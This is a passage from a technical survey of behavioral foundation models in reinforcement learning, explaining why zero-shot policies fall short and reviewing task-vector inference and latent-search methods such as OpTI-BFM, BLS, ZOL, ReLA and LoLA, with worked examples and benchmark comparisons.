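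Zheng and colleagues checked several other explanations for the error. It persisted at learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001, with a different network design, and with FB's usual training loss. They had replaced the strict choice of the best action with a softer one to make the policy differentiable, and varying the softness changed the error but did not eliminate it. A second environment, with five states in a ring and some random transitions, gave the same result.

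The test shows that FB can miss the exact solution even when training is the only obstacle, but it is weaker evidence about the gap in performance. The entries of the successor measure in this test can be as large as 9, so a squared error of 0.04 is small, and a divergence of 0.01 means the policies were close to optimal. One-step FB also had an easier target, the visits of one fixed policy. It improves on that policy only once, so it can converge perfectly and still select a policy far from the best. The errors may well be larger on a robot with thousands of times more to learn, but how much larger can't be inferred from a three-state environment.

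Training a policy further on its own projected reward, using the pretraining data, tests whether it is undertrained. A perfectly pretrained policy would not improve. If the score rises, better pretraining would help every later task and has to be done only once, whereas extra training for a single reward has to be repeated for each new one.

### Rewarding states missing from the data

If state 1 never appeared in the data in the four-state example with reward (1, 0, 0, 0), all the labels would be zero and the regression would give z = (0, 0). The reward (1, −1, 0, 0) also produced this vector, but for a different reason. Here, labelling more of the old data would not help, but a single visit to state 1 would, because it would make the first number in z positive.

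Missing data can also harm the policy itself, because it wasn't trained on the states that matter. One sign of this is a large difference between the return the model predicts and the return the robot earns, since Jeen found that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from its dataset. Researchers studying a different cause can rule this one out by training on data with wide coverage, as Jeen did when studying agents that observe only part of the state.

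A dataset's quality depends on more than its coverage. Zheng and colleagues trained FB and one-step FB on three kinds of data from ant mazes in OGBench: the default data, data with poorer coverage of low-reward regions than the default, and data consisting of highly suboptimal trajectories. The poorer coverage made little difference and sometimes helped, but the suboptimal trajectories lowered the scores of both methods. The researchers suggest that gaps in coverage matter less if the data includes high-reward transitions, and that poor trajectories add noise when the user infers z.

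Sparse data may also hurt the policy by making the features worse. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns features by predicting how they will change from one state to the next, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming too similar. The method succeeded with low-coverage data on which earlier methods did poorly. Better features can therefore make up for some missing data, but no method can learn about a reward from data that contain nothing relevant to it. In that case the agent has to collect new transitions, which is a reason to fine-tune online.

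### Behaviors outside the family

A small change to the earlier example can remove the good policy from the family. Left now leads to state 1 and right to state 2, and the agent stays wherever it arrives. The two states have the same features, so left and right have equal value under every task vector, and pretraining doesn't teach the policy network to prefer left. If the network happens to go right for every z, no choice of z will bring the agent to state 1. Training the network's weights on the true reward would solve the task easily.

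*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which even an exact FB model lacks the right policy. The example has one state and two actions, and the goal is to use both actions equally often. FB's policies pick the action with the highest value, so they may always take the same one. This limitation matters for goals that depend on the overall pattern of visits, such as exploring evenly, but not for ordinary reward functions, for which some policy without randomness is always optimal.

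Developers sometimes narrow the family of policies on purpose, as with FB-CPR's bonus for humanlike movement. If a reward requires a gait very unlike a human's, the family may contain no good policy for it, even if the features describe the reward perfectly.

A missing behavior shows up as a score that stops rising during latent search, which adjusts only the task vector, while a policy with trainable weights keeps improving on the same reward. Fixing this requires fine-tuning the weights or adding new components to the model. Both take more training than adjusting the few hundred numbers in the task vector, so it is worth ruling out the other causes first.

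### An experiment that separates the causes

Sikchi and colleagues tried to separate several of these causes in one experiment. They took models pretrained with FB, HILP and PSM and froze the policy networks. They then used TD3 to train a task vector z and a critic for 3 million steps, starting both from random values instead of the zero-shot task vector and the pretrained value estimates. TD3 could change the policy only by changing z, so they call the method TD3-z.

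They ran TD3-z with the true reward and with the projected reward. They ran each version offline, on the ExORL data, and online, with new transitions from the simulator. They averaged the results over all the walker, quadruped and cheetah tasks, with five random seeds. They left out a fourth environment, in which a point moves through a maze, because TD3 explores it poorly online. They also left out FB-CPR, which had learned online and had no offline dataset to train on.

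| Reward used in training | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | Offline | Can improve on the zero-shot policy, by about 10–15% for HILP and PSM |
| Projected | Online | Performance can drop |
| True | Offline | Better than with the projected reward |
| True | Online | Best overall |

The 10–15% gain for HILP and PSM came without a new reward, new data or new policies. If pretraining had worked perfectly, the zero-shot policy would already have been optimal for its projected reward on these data. Sikchi and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to imperfect pretraining, which has to optimize all the policies at once.

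Replacing the projected reward with the true one shows how much the projection hurts performance. The agent still searches the same family of policies on the same offline transitions, so the further improvement comes from information lost in projecting the reward onto the features. This improvement also confirms that the family contained policies better suited to the true reward, as in the example where z = (0, 1) outperformed the z found by regression.

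New transitions helped when they were labelled with true rewards, but could hurt when they were labelled with projected ones. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that the projected reward, which was fitted to the old data by regression, became less accurate in states unlike those in that data. An agent that trains on it gets better at earning a reward that is less and less related to the task. A user who lets a robot practise online therefore needs to measure the true reward throughout.

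The experiment does not show exactly how much of the gap each cause explains. TD3-z may fail to find the best task vector, so its score is not an upper limit on the family's performance. ReLA, which starts from the zero-shot vector and uses the pretrained values, found better policies in 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, a fifteenth of the steps TD3-z used online. Training online also changes more than the coverage of the data, because the agent can try an action it has overvalued and correct the mistake. The averages combine many tasks, and the main cause may differ between them.

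A larger omission is that the experiment tests only policies from the pretrained family. It shows that some of them beat the zero-shot policy, but not how they compare with the best policy outside the family. Suppose latent search raises a score from 600 to 700. If a policy with freely trained weights would reach 710, the search has closed 91% of the gap and there is little reason to fine-tune the weights. If that policy would reach 950, the search has closed only 29%, and the family probably lacks the behavior that the task needs. One more run, with TD3 training all of the policy's weights on the true reward for the same 3 million steps, would distinguish these cases.

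## Correcting the task vector without training a network

Changing the task vector while keeping every network fixed takes the least computation of any way to improve a zero-shot policy. Finding a better vector takes seconds, and the pretrained model stays intact for the next task, so it makes sense to try this before any training. It can only help if the model's family of policies already contains a better one, or if the user lacks the reward labels to find the policy that regression would select.

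### The cost of reward labels

Regression often uses more reward-labelled states than Touati and colleagues' 10,000 per task. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) follows a common practice of using 50,000. In a simulator with a formula for the reward, computing these labels takes almost no time. But the user may not have the pretraining data, which can be proprietary. And if a robot's only sensor is a camera, a program can't easily tell from one image whether the robot has succeeded. If a person had to judge 50,000 images at two seconds each, the labelling would take about 28 hours per task, while the regression would solve its fifty equations almost instantly.

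Some rewards can't be computed for stored states. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) give the examples of direct user feedback and electricity prices, which an agent can observe only by acting. Touati and Ollivier (2021) handled this by running an exploration policy again and labeling the states it visits with rewards. Bagot and colleagues object that the user often has only a random policy to explore with, which may take a very long time to reach the states that matter, and that the user has to guess how much data will be enough.

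### Learning the reward while acting

Rupf and colleagues' method, OpTI-BFM, lets the BFM collect its own labels. The robot starts with none and receives a reward after every step. At each step the method does the following:

1. It estimates the reward weights from the rewards seen so far: ẑ = V⁻¹ Σ φ(sᵢ)rᵢ, where V = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ. This is the usual regression, except that the small term λI makes V invertible even before there are any data.
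2. It works out which other weights are still plausible. These are the vectors w for which (w − ẑ)ᵀV(w − ẑ) ≤ β². They form an ellipsoid around ẑ, narrow in directions the robot has learned a lot about and wide in the others.
3. It gives each candidate policy the benefit of the doubt, by computing the return the policy would earn under the most favorable plausible weights. The highest such return is ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀV⁻¹ψ(s, z)), and the method chooses the z that maximizes it.
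4. The robot takes one action with π_z, and the new state and reward go into the two sums.

In the earlier example of a reward that depends on speed and torso height, V might be diagonal, with entries of 100 for speed and 4 for height, because the robot has learned much more about speed. The estimated weights are 1 and 0.5. One policy would accumulate 40 units of speed and 12 of height, and another 30 and 20, so their estimated returns are 46 and 40. The square roots are 7.2 and 10.4. With β = 2, the optimistic scores are 60.4 and 60.9, so the robot tries the second policy, which has a lower estimated return but could teach it more about height. If it learns enough to raise the height entry to 25 and the estimated weights stay the same, the scores become 55.3 and 50, and the robot goes back to the first policy.

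Searching all possible task vectors would be slow, so Rupf and colleagues sample 128 from the plausible region and score each with the pretrained successor features. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, a step takes 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 for running a policy alone, so five 1,000-step episodes take about 18 seconds of computing.

The method comes from research on linear bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses a vector and receives its inner product with an unknown weight vector, plus noise. With a well-trained BFM, the expected return from a starting state s₀ is ψ(s₀, z)·z_r, where z_r holds the true reward weights, so choosing a policy for an episode resembles choosing a vector in a bandit. The robot has an advantage over the bandit player because it sees the reward at every step, not just the total. Rupf and colleagues prove that regression on the separate rewards narrows the plausible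 region at least as fast as regression on the totals, up to a constant factor.

This connection lets them bound the *regret*, the total return lost over n episodes compared with using z_r from the start. The expected regret is at most Õ(d√n), where d is the number of features and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as d/√n, and halving it takes about four times as many episodes. The proof requires that

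- the successor features are exact and every policy is optimal for its own task vector;
- the reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise;
- the search in step 3 finds the true maximum;
- the features and the weights have limited size.

It also covers only a version that keeps z fixed during each episode. In the experiments, performance improved faster when z changed at every step, but both versions eventually performed equally well.

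Ordinary inference aims for π_z with the true weights, so the theorem guarantees recovery of the zero-shot policy but not that its gap to a task-specific policy will close. Real models also violate the assumptions of exact successor features and linear rewards. Rupf and colleagues repeat the analysis with an error of up to ζ in the reward and ξ in the successor features. This adds terms of order ζnd and ξn√(dn) to the bound, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss goes to zero. The actual regret can't grow faster than n because the loss in each episode is limited, but the ξ term does, so the bound becomes uninformative over many episodes.

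Rupf and colleagues ran OpTI-BFM on FB models of the walker, cheetah and quadruped, with four tasks each and three random seeds. Within five episodes, using 5,000 labels, it matched regression with 50,000 labels on all 12 tasks. LoLA, which searches for z without using the linear relation between features and rewards, improved more slowly when it also started without labels. A simpler variant of OpTI-BFM, which uses Thompson sampling to draw z at random from the current belief instead of searching optimistically, did clearly worse on the cheetah.

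These results use the best of three β values for each robot. A user with one new task can't choose β this way without running more episodes, although the researchers report that the choice mattered little.

The robot can also use fewer labels by requesting them only when they would narrow the plausible region enough. In the easier tasks, this cut the number of labels by a further factor of ten or more without hurting performance. Collecting the same number of labels takes more episodes, so this approach is worthwhile when a person's time is more valuable than the robot's.

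Rupf and colleagues also deliberately violated the method's assumptions in tests on the cheetah. When they added errors to the successor features, the method became no better than random only once the errors were about three times as large as the features' usual maximum length. Increasing the part of the reward that the features can't express hurt OpTI-BFM slightly more than ordinary regression on some tasks, probably because OpTI-BFM uses the linear model both to choose where to go and to interpret what it observes there.

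In an experiment on the walker, the target speed changed gradually during a single episode of 30,000 steps. The method followed the change once it gave older rewards less weight. This would suit a user who keeps revising the reward.

Sparse rewards are harder because most steps reveal only where the reward is not. In a medium-sized AntMaze, OpTI-BFM first explored the whole maze and then stayed at the goal. Within a few episodes, its success rate came close to that of ordinary inference. The researchers had made the task easier by enlarging the goal to a full cell of the maze and letting the episode continue after the robot reached it.

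Bagot and colleagues' method, USF-UCB, chooses z by almost the same formula. They tested it on a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. In one version, each feature marks one region of the grid, so V counts the visits to each region, and the optimistic bonus is larger for policies that lead to rarely visited regions. The agent covered the regions at least as fast as one that walked through every cell, but it never reached some cells. A BFM with these features can't distinguish cells in the same region, so visiting all of them would usually waste time, but the agent would miss the reward if the only one were in an unvisited corner.

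USF-UCB found the best policy after about 100 to 150 noisy rewards, while labelling every cell once would take only 81. The experiment shows that a BFM can direct its own exploration, but not that this reduces the number of labels needed. Bagot and colleagues also set the exploration schedule by hand. They bound the regret only by a sum of uncertainties, and they do not establish how fast that sum grows.

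### Getting a better policy from the same labels

OpTI-BFM is useful when labels are scarce. Even with plenty of labels, a user may get a poor policy because regression is biased towards common states. Tu and colleagues address this with BLS ("beyond least squares"), which starts from the regression's task vector and improves it by gradient descent, without updating any network.

BLS divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N of all the others. It then lowers the soft-margin loss

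L(z) = log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z)

The states in G with the lowest predicted rewards contribute most to the first sum, and the states in N with the highest predicted rewards contribute most to the second. Lowering L therefore pushes the two sets' predictions apart where they overlap most. A simpler loss that compared only the worst prediction in each set would ignore the other overlaps. To keep the predicted rewards roughly right, BLS also penalizes the average squared change from the regression's predictions, with weight λ.

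In the earlier four-state example, regression sent the agent to states 3 and 4 because state 1, which has the highest reward, was rare. Suppose that 1 of 100 labelled states is state 1, 49 are state 2, and the other 50 are states 3 and 4. A task vector (a, b) predicts a reward of a in states 1 and 2 and b in states 3 and 4. If G contains only state 1, the loss is

L = −a + log(49eᵃ + 50eᵇ) = log(49 + 50e^(b−a))

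The loss falls as a rises relative to b, so the agent comes to prefer states 1 and 2. BLS can correct a bias towards common states, but it can't add information that the features lack, so the agent still can't tell state 1 from state 2.

Tu and colleagues justify the soft margin by arguing that a good policy spends more time in high-reward states, so predictions that rank states correctly should select a policy that visits roughly the right states. They present this as an empirical observation, not a theorem. The 500 gradient steps add little computation, taking less than a second on OGBench and 1.4 seconds on the humanoid with an RTX 4090. BLS does not reduce the number of labels, which was 10,000 for most tasks and 50,000 for the humanoid.

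On OGBench, where rewards only indicate success, they compared BLS with regression for five kinds of pretrained features. The table gives mean success rates in percent over nine domains, with three random seeds.

| Features | Regression, from body and object positions | BLS, from body and object positions | Regression, from images | BLS, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
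| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

The averages improve in every case, but results on some tasks get worse. With FB, for example, success in one of the large mazes fell from 52% to 46%. For comparison with HILP, Tu and colleagues also trained a goal-conditioned agent, which is told the goal directly. It succeeded in 37.7% of attempts, less often than HILP with BLS, though it was still better at some manipulation tasks. It also had to learn to reach many goals, so an agent trained for a single goal might have been harder to match.

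The gains are smaller when rewards vary smoothly. The mean score on 20 Control Suite tasks rose from 563 to 619, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from the eight tasks in which a point moves through a maze. On the walker, cheetah and quadruped, the mean rose by less than 4%.

On the humanoid, BLS raised the average from plain regression's 50% of an expert's return to 65%. However, FB-CPR's developers use a stronger starting point, a weighted regression that gives high-reward states far more influence. It reaches 61% without BLS and 70% with it. The 61% matches the earlier comparison of FB-CPR with TD3 trained online, so the expert is probably that TD3 agent. If so, BLS closed a little over a fifth of the remaining gap to TD3 in 1.4 seconds.

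BLS also helps explain why models with many features fail. On a medium-sized AntMaze, regression's success rate with HILP fell from 74% at 50 dimensions to 9% at 500, while BLS achieved 88% and 80% with the same two models. The larger model therefore still contained good policies for this maze, but regression failed to find them. Bendib and colleagues had attributed a similar collapse on the cheetah and walker to unfinished policies. Their explanation may hold for those robots, but trying another inference rule is a quick way to check before pretraining again.

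The size of the penalty λ matters more than the definition of the high-reward set. On the Control Suite, labeling anywhere from the top 3% to the top 50% of states "high-reward" gave similar benefits. Sparse rewards needed a small λ, and smooth rewards needed a large one. Tu and colleagues also chose different values for different features. A user can usually tell whether a reward is sparse, but may need a few test episodes to choose λ.

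*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* describes another way to avoid the bias towards common states. Its method, ZOL, gives each labelled state a weight that depends on how often the candidate policy would visit it. An FB model already contains this information in the product F·B. Averaging F over starting states gives a vector μ(z), and the weight of a labelled state s is

w(s) = (1 − γ) μ(z)·B(s)

A weight of 3 means that the policy would visit the state three times as often as it occurs in the data. The average of w(s)r(s) over the labelled states estimates how well the policy would do on the task. ZOL raises this average by gradient ascent on z, usually in 100 or 200 steps. The robot takes no actions during this search.

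Since μ(z) is the same for every labelled state, the average of w(s)r(s) is (1 − γ) μ(z)·E[B(s)r(s)], where E[B(s)r(s)] is the task vector that FB's usual formula gives. The estimate is therefore FB's prediction of the return, multiplied by a constant. If pretraining had been perfect, the usual task vector would already maximize this estimate. ZOL can improve on that vector only because pretraining was imperfect, or because of its adjustments to the estimate. These adjustments force the weights to be positive and to average 1, penalize weights far from 1, and discourage large changes in z.

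ZOL raised FB's mean score on 16 Control Suite tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6%. The paper reports 10% because it averages the percentage gains on each task, which gives heavy weight to the cheetah's rise from 125 to 190 in running. ZOL's scores also come from settings chosen separately for each task. When the researchers tried 72 combinations of settings on all 16 tasks, the averages for individual settings were between 594 and 597, hardly above FB's score. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing settings on the test tasks, which a user could do only by running the robot.

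ZOL also showed little benefit in an outside test by Tu and colleagues, averaging 40.2% across their nine OGBench domains, compared with 40.8% for regression. It raised the success rate in a scene with several objects from 8% to 34% but did worse in several mazes. Starting BLS from ZOL's task vector gave 44.3%, about the same as starting it from regression's. BLS has stronger evidence as a general method, but ZOL may be worth trying when BLS fails on an FB model.

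### Comparison with agents trained on rewards to adapt

*Meta-reinforcement learning* could also produce a robot that learns a new reward within a few episodes. Developers train an agent with rewards on many related tasks and give it a memory, so that it learns to use its first episodes on a new task to identify it. Like a BFM, the agent then adapts without updating its networks. Because OpTI-BFM removed the need for a labelled dataset, researchers can test both kinds of agent in the same way. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* and then combined them in an agent called MetaBFM.

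The first environment was a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden reward in each cell. The agent sees a label instead of its true position, and each version of the environment scrambles the labels differently, so a step to the right may lead to any label. With one fixed scrambling, the BFM adapted to new rewards over six episodes, although it had never trained on a real reward. The meta-trained agent needed training on many reward functions before it could adapt to new ones.

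When the training data came from several scramblings, the BFM's performance collapsed, even on the scramblings it had trained on, while the meta-trained agent improved with more variety. The task vector specifies the BFM's goal but not which environment it is in, so the BFM learns actions that compromise between environments and may suit none of them.

The same problem appeared in a milder form on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded motions. When Grigsby and colleagues varied wind and gravity during training, the error in joint positions was 133, compared with 117 for a model trained without these variations. Adding a network that infers the current conditions reduced the error to 122.

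Plain BFMs that had to collect their own training data also scored far below ones trained on recorded exploration on Control Suite tasks. A half-trained policy repeats a narrow range of behavior, so the data never cover enough of the environment. With the recorded data, inferring the task online instead of from a labelled dataset reduced performance only slightly, which supports Rupf and colleagues' results.

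To address these failures, MetaBFM adds two parts to a BFM trained with TD-JEPA. One is a sequence model that reads recent states and actions and summarizes how the environment responds. It learns without rewards, by predicting the next state in a compressed form and recovering the action that led there. The BFM receives this summary as part of the state.

The other is a second critic, Q_R, trained on a mixture of real rewards and a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The actor learns to maximize

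(1 − α) ψ·z + α Q_R

and a second number, β, sets the share of real reward in Q_R. Training draws both numbers at random and gives them to the actor, so a user can set them afterwards. With α = 0 and β = 0, the agent acts as a BFM and infers z by Thompson sampling. With α = 1 and β = 0, it explores. With both at 1, it follows rewards like an ordinary meta-trained agent.

Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 10,000 variants of the walker's body, using only the reward for walking forward, and then tested it on new bodies. At walking forward, it matched the meta-trained agent when following rewards and did noticeably worse in BFM mode. The order reversed for walking backward, crouching, and walking in a crouch. The meta-trained agent failed to follow these new rewards, while MetaBFM in BFM mode kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had trained with.

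A navigation task with wind gave a similar result. MetaBFM learned to reach goals in a direction that training had never rewarded, although it took more than 20 episodes to reach its best performance.

MetaBFM gives up some of the independence from rewards that makes a BFM attractive. Someone has to write training rewards, and each training run took between 12 and 36 hours on one graphics card. For the robot-arm tasks in the MetaWorld benchmark, training also started from data produced by a separate meta-reinforcement-learning run that took several days. None of this has to be repeated for a new reward, so each new task still needs only a few episodes and the inference. But the user has to choose α and β, and the better choice depends on how closely the new task resembles the training rewards.

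On MetaWorld, MetaBFM matched the meta-trained agent on the 45 training tasks, but it failed on the five held-out tasks both in BFM mode and when following rewards. In BFM mode, its success rate stayed near zero however much randomness the researchers allowed in choosing z. They then replaced the reward in all 50 environments with one for moving the gripper to a hidden point, choosing only points near places the agent had visited while exploring. BFM mode now improved over many episodes, while the other modes remained near chance. The agent could use movements it had practised for a new goal, but changing the task vector did not give it the manipulation skills the held-out tasks required.

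## Searching the pretrained policies by online interaction

OpTI-BFM and BLS infer which states carry reward, but they work well only if the pretrained policy for the resulting task vector is good. Latent search instead runs pretrained policies in the environment, measures the reward they earn, and adjusts the task vector accordingly. Sikchi and colleagues developed two such methods. ReLA (Residual Latent Adaptation) trains a small network to correct the pretrained value estimates, while LoLA (Lookahead Latent Adaptation) compares short runs of several policies. Both start from the zero-shot task vector and leave the BFM's networks unchanged.

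### ReLA: a frozen value estimate and a learned correction

ReLA needs a critic for the true reward, and it gets most of one from the BFM. Let z_r be the task vector found by regression, which stays fixed, and let z be the vector that ReLA adjusts. The true reward is the sum of the projected and residual rewards:

r = φ·z_r + (r − φ·z_r)

The Q-function of π_z is its successor measure M multiplied by the reward, so it splits in the same way:

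Q(s, a) = M·(φ·z_r) + M·(r − φ·z_r)

= ψ(s, a, z)·z_r + Q_res(s, a)

The BFM already supplies the first term, because M·φ is ψ, the successor features. ReLA trains a *residual critic* to estimate the other term, Q_res, which is the return the policy would earn from the residual reward alone.

In the earlier four-state example, the residual reward was 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2. From state 4, going left passes through state 1, and going right leads to state 2 for good. With a discount of 0.98, the values are:

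| Action | Frozen part | Residual part | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | 25 | −25 | 0 |

The zero-shot policy goes right. As the agent stays in state 2 and earns nothing, the residual critic lowers its estimate for going right. Once that estimate falls below −24.5, going left has the higher total, even if the agent has never tried it and the residual estimate for going left is still zero. ReLA can then increase the estimated value by moving z towards a policy that goes left.

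For an FB model, Sikchi and colleagues prove that the residual part is a product of the error in the successor measure and the error in the reward, provided that training has brought F to a stationary point of its loss. If either error is zero, there is nothing to correct, and if both are small, a small network may be enough. Their residual critic has two layers of 64 units, compared with 1,024 units per layer for a critic trained from scratch.

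At each step in the environment, ReLA does the following:

1. The robot takes the action π_z(s) plus some random noise, and ReLA stores the transition and its reward.
2. ReLA draws batches of stored transitions and computes a target for each, y = r + γ(ψ(s′, a′, z_r)·z_r + Q_res(s′, a′)), where a′ = π_z(s′). It adjusts the residual critic so that ψ(s, a, z_r)·z_r + Q_res(s, a) comes closer to y.
3. It moves z in the direction that raises the average of ψ(s, π_z(s), z_r)·z_r + Q_res(s, π_z(s)) over the stored states.

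The last step multiplies the critic's gradient, which measures how the value changes with the action, by the frozen actor's gradient, which measures how the action changes with z. The product gives a direction for updating z, which has at most a few hundred components, while the actor has millions of weights.

These formulas use ψ(s, a, z_r), whereas the derivation used ψ(s, a, z). ReLA keeps the frozen part at its value for the zero-shot policy even after z moves. The residual critic therefore also has to learn the difference in projected return between the current policy and the zero-shot policy. That difference is zero at the start and can become large if z moves far, so the correction may not stay as small as the derivation suggests.

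### LoLA: comparing policies from the same state

A new critic is unreliable until it has trained on enough transitions, and ReLA may move z in the wrong direction in the meantime. LoLA avoids this by training no critic. It draws task vectors from a normal distribution whose mean μ starts at z_r, and shifts μ towards the vectors that earn the most reward. For each update, it does the following:

1. It resets the simulator to a starting state, which can be a state that the robot visited earlier.
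2. It draws five task vectors and runs each one's policy from that same state for a fixed number of steps, n.
3. It scores each run by R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ ψ(s_end, π_z(s_end), z)·z_r. The last term is the BFM's frozen estimate of what the policy would earn after the run ends.
4. It compares each score with the mean of the other four, and moves μ towards the vectors that did better and away from those that did worse.

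Suppose the five returns are 10, 12, 8, 15 and 5. The run that scored 15 has an *advantage* of 15 − 8.75 = 6.25, because the other four runs average 8.75. The table also shows how far one component of each task vector was from μ, using made-up numbers.

| Return | Mean of the other four | Advantage | Distance from μ | Advantage × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
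| 8 | 10.5 | −2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 8.75 | 6.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 11.25 | −6.25 | −0.4 | 2.5 |

For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gradient for this component is the mean of the last column, 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, μ rises by 0.22. The two bad runs also push μ up, because their values for this component were below μ. LoLA makes the same calculation for every component, averages over the starting states, and rescales the vector to its usual length.

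The mean return of the other runs is called a *leave-one-out baseline*. Without it, the positive returns would pull μ towards all five vectors, including the worst. That pull would cancel out over many samples, but with only five it could easily outweigh the differences between returns. With the baseline, adding 100 to every return leaves the advantages unchanged. Leaving out a run's own return also keeps the gradient unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on the vector being evaluated.

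Using the same starting state makes the comparison fairer. If one humanoid started upright and another on the floor, the difference in their returns would depend more on their starting positions than on their task vectors.

A discount of 0.98 reduces the weight of the frozen estimate in step 3 to 13% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 250, the two run lengths that Sikchi and colleagues mostly used. LoLA therefore depends mainly on measured rewards, but it needs more interaction for each update. Five runs from each of two starting states, at 100 to 250 steps per run, take 1,000 to 2,500 steps.

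### Gains over the zero-shot policy

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on 64 tasks. They used FB, HILP and PSM models for 19 Control Suite tasks, which involve a walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a point moving through a maze. They used FB-CPR for the 45 HumEnv tasks. Each run lasted up to 300 episodes, with five random seeds, and each evaluation averaged 50 episodes. For each BFM, they reported the settings that worked best across all tasks.

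Latent search improved on the zero-shot policy by 10–30% on the Control Suite and 40–50% on HumEnv. Within 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10% and 40%, respectively. Twenty HumEnv episodes are 6,000 steps, or 200 seconds of simulated movement. If these episodes count all of LoLA's interaction, the 40% gain took at most about six updates.

Sikchi and colleagues report that ten episodes of LoLA raised the return from 48.1 to 247.4 on one HumEnv task, moving backward in a low posture. The pretrained family already contained a far better policy for this task than the one inference had selected.

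LoLA improved steadily with all four BFMs. With the three offline BFMs, ReLA's average fell below the zero-shot score early in training, mostly because of the point maze, where TD3-based methods explore poorly. Without the maze tasks, the drop was much smaller. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic, which trains only on new transitions that differ from the pretraining data. They used the same learning rate everywhere, although earlier work had found that a smaller one helped in the maze. ReLA's average did not drop with FB-CPR, possibly because that model was pretrained online.

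Performance dropped further with methods that updated the policy's weights, and on the humanoid these methods lost the pretrained behavior within a few steps. A bad weight update can produce a policy that falls over because, unlike an update to z, it isn't restricted to policies that the BFM has trained.

ReLA also moved much further from the zero-shot vector than LoLA, but their scores on the Control Suite were similar after 300 episodes. So quite different task vectors can select policies that earn about the same return. This makes the search easier, because it does not have to find one particular vector.

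LoLA also runs much faster than ReLA, at about 2,200 environment steps per second against 14 on Sikchi and colleagues' hardware. They attribute the difference to gradient computation, which ReLA does through the BFM's large value and policy networks and LoLA does only for μ. At these speeds, 300 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about six hours with ReLA and just over two minutes with LoLA. HumEnv's humanoid acts 30 times a second, so a physical robot acting at that rate would have to pause for ReLA's updates or update less often. LoLA's speed depends on a fast simulator, so a physical robot would not benefit from it.

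### Which parts of the pretrained model help

Both methods reuse the BFM's policies, zero-shot task vector and value estimates. Sikchi and colleagues removed the task vector and the value estimates in turn to find out how much each contributed.

The starting vector mattered most. When the search started from a random z, scores began lower and took much longer to catch up, if at all. Reward-labelled data are therefore still valuable for latent search, even when the vector they yield needs improvement.

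The value estimates made little difference to LoLA, as expected from their low weight after 100 or 250 steps. They helped ReLA on the Control Suite but not on HumEnv. The benefit was clearest when ReLA started from a random vector. It almost matched the best method with the frozen value estimate, but did much worse with a critic trained from scratch. One likely reason is that the frozen estimate still contains z_r, so the gradient can steer even a random z towards actions that suit the projected reward.

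The earlier 3-million-step search had neither of these advantages and also did worse than ReLA. The task vector is short enough to search, but much of the speed comes from starting the search from a good vector.

### A retest with smaller gains

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* compares both methods with ZOL, which needs no interaction. Training lasted 300 episodes with five random seeds, as in the original experiments. The table shows the average of the reported scores over four tasks for each robot.

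| Environment | FB, zero-shot | LoLA | ReLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 809 | 793 | 671 |
| Cheetah | 459 | 513 | 448 |
| Quadruped | 441 | 481 | 567 |
| Point maze | 662 | 681 | 658 |
| All 16 tasks | 593 | 617 | 586 |

LoLA's overall gain was only 4%, and two thirds of it came from one task, cheetah walking, where the score rose from 544 to 801. ReLA raised the quadruped's scores by 28% but lowered the walker's by 17%. The walker's score for walking fell from 922 to 590, so the decline was not just a temporary dip at the start of training.

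The retest differs from the original in that its LoLA settings include options for training a critic, which Sikchi and colleagues' LoLA doesn't have. The researchers were also comparing the methods with their own, whose settings they chose task by task. Still, the results are a reason not to count on a 10–30% gain for a new robot, and to keep the zero-shot vector in case the search lowers performance.

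On eight OGBench datasets, the average success rate was 45% for FB, 42% after LoLA and 39% after ReLA. The individual results vary so much that these decreases could be noise, but there is no sign of a general improvement. ReLA raised the success rate from 68% to 77% in one large maze but lowered it from 62% to 40% in a medium-sized one.

Sparse rewards make this kind of search hard. If none of LoLA's five runs reaches the goal, they all receive the same reward, and their advantages depend entirely on the frozen value estimates, the least reliable part of the score. ReLA has a similar problem, since its residual critic can't learn the value of reaching the goal until the robot has reached it.

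### Distance from a task-specific policy

Sikchi and colleagues do not compare the final policies with ones trained to convergence on a single task, so their percentages do not show how much of the gap latent search closed.

Tirinzoni and colleagues found that FB-CPR reached 61% of the humanoid score of TD3 trained online. If latent search raised FB-CPR's score by 40–50%, it would reach about 85–92% of TD3's score and close roughly 60–80% of the gap. That would be impressive for a method that changes only about 256 numbers, but this rough estimate assumes that both papers average over tasks in the same way.

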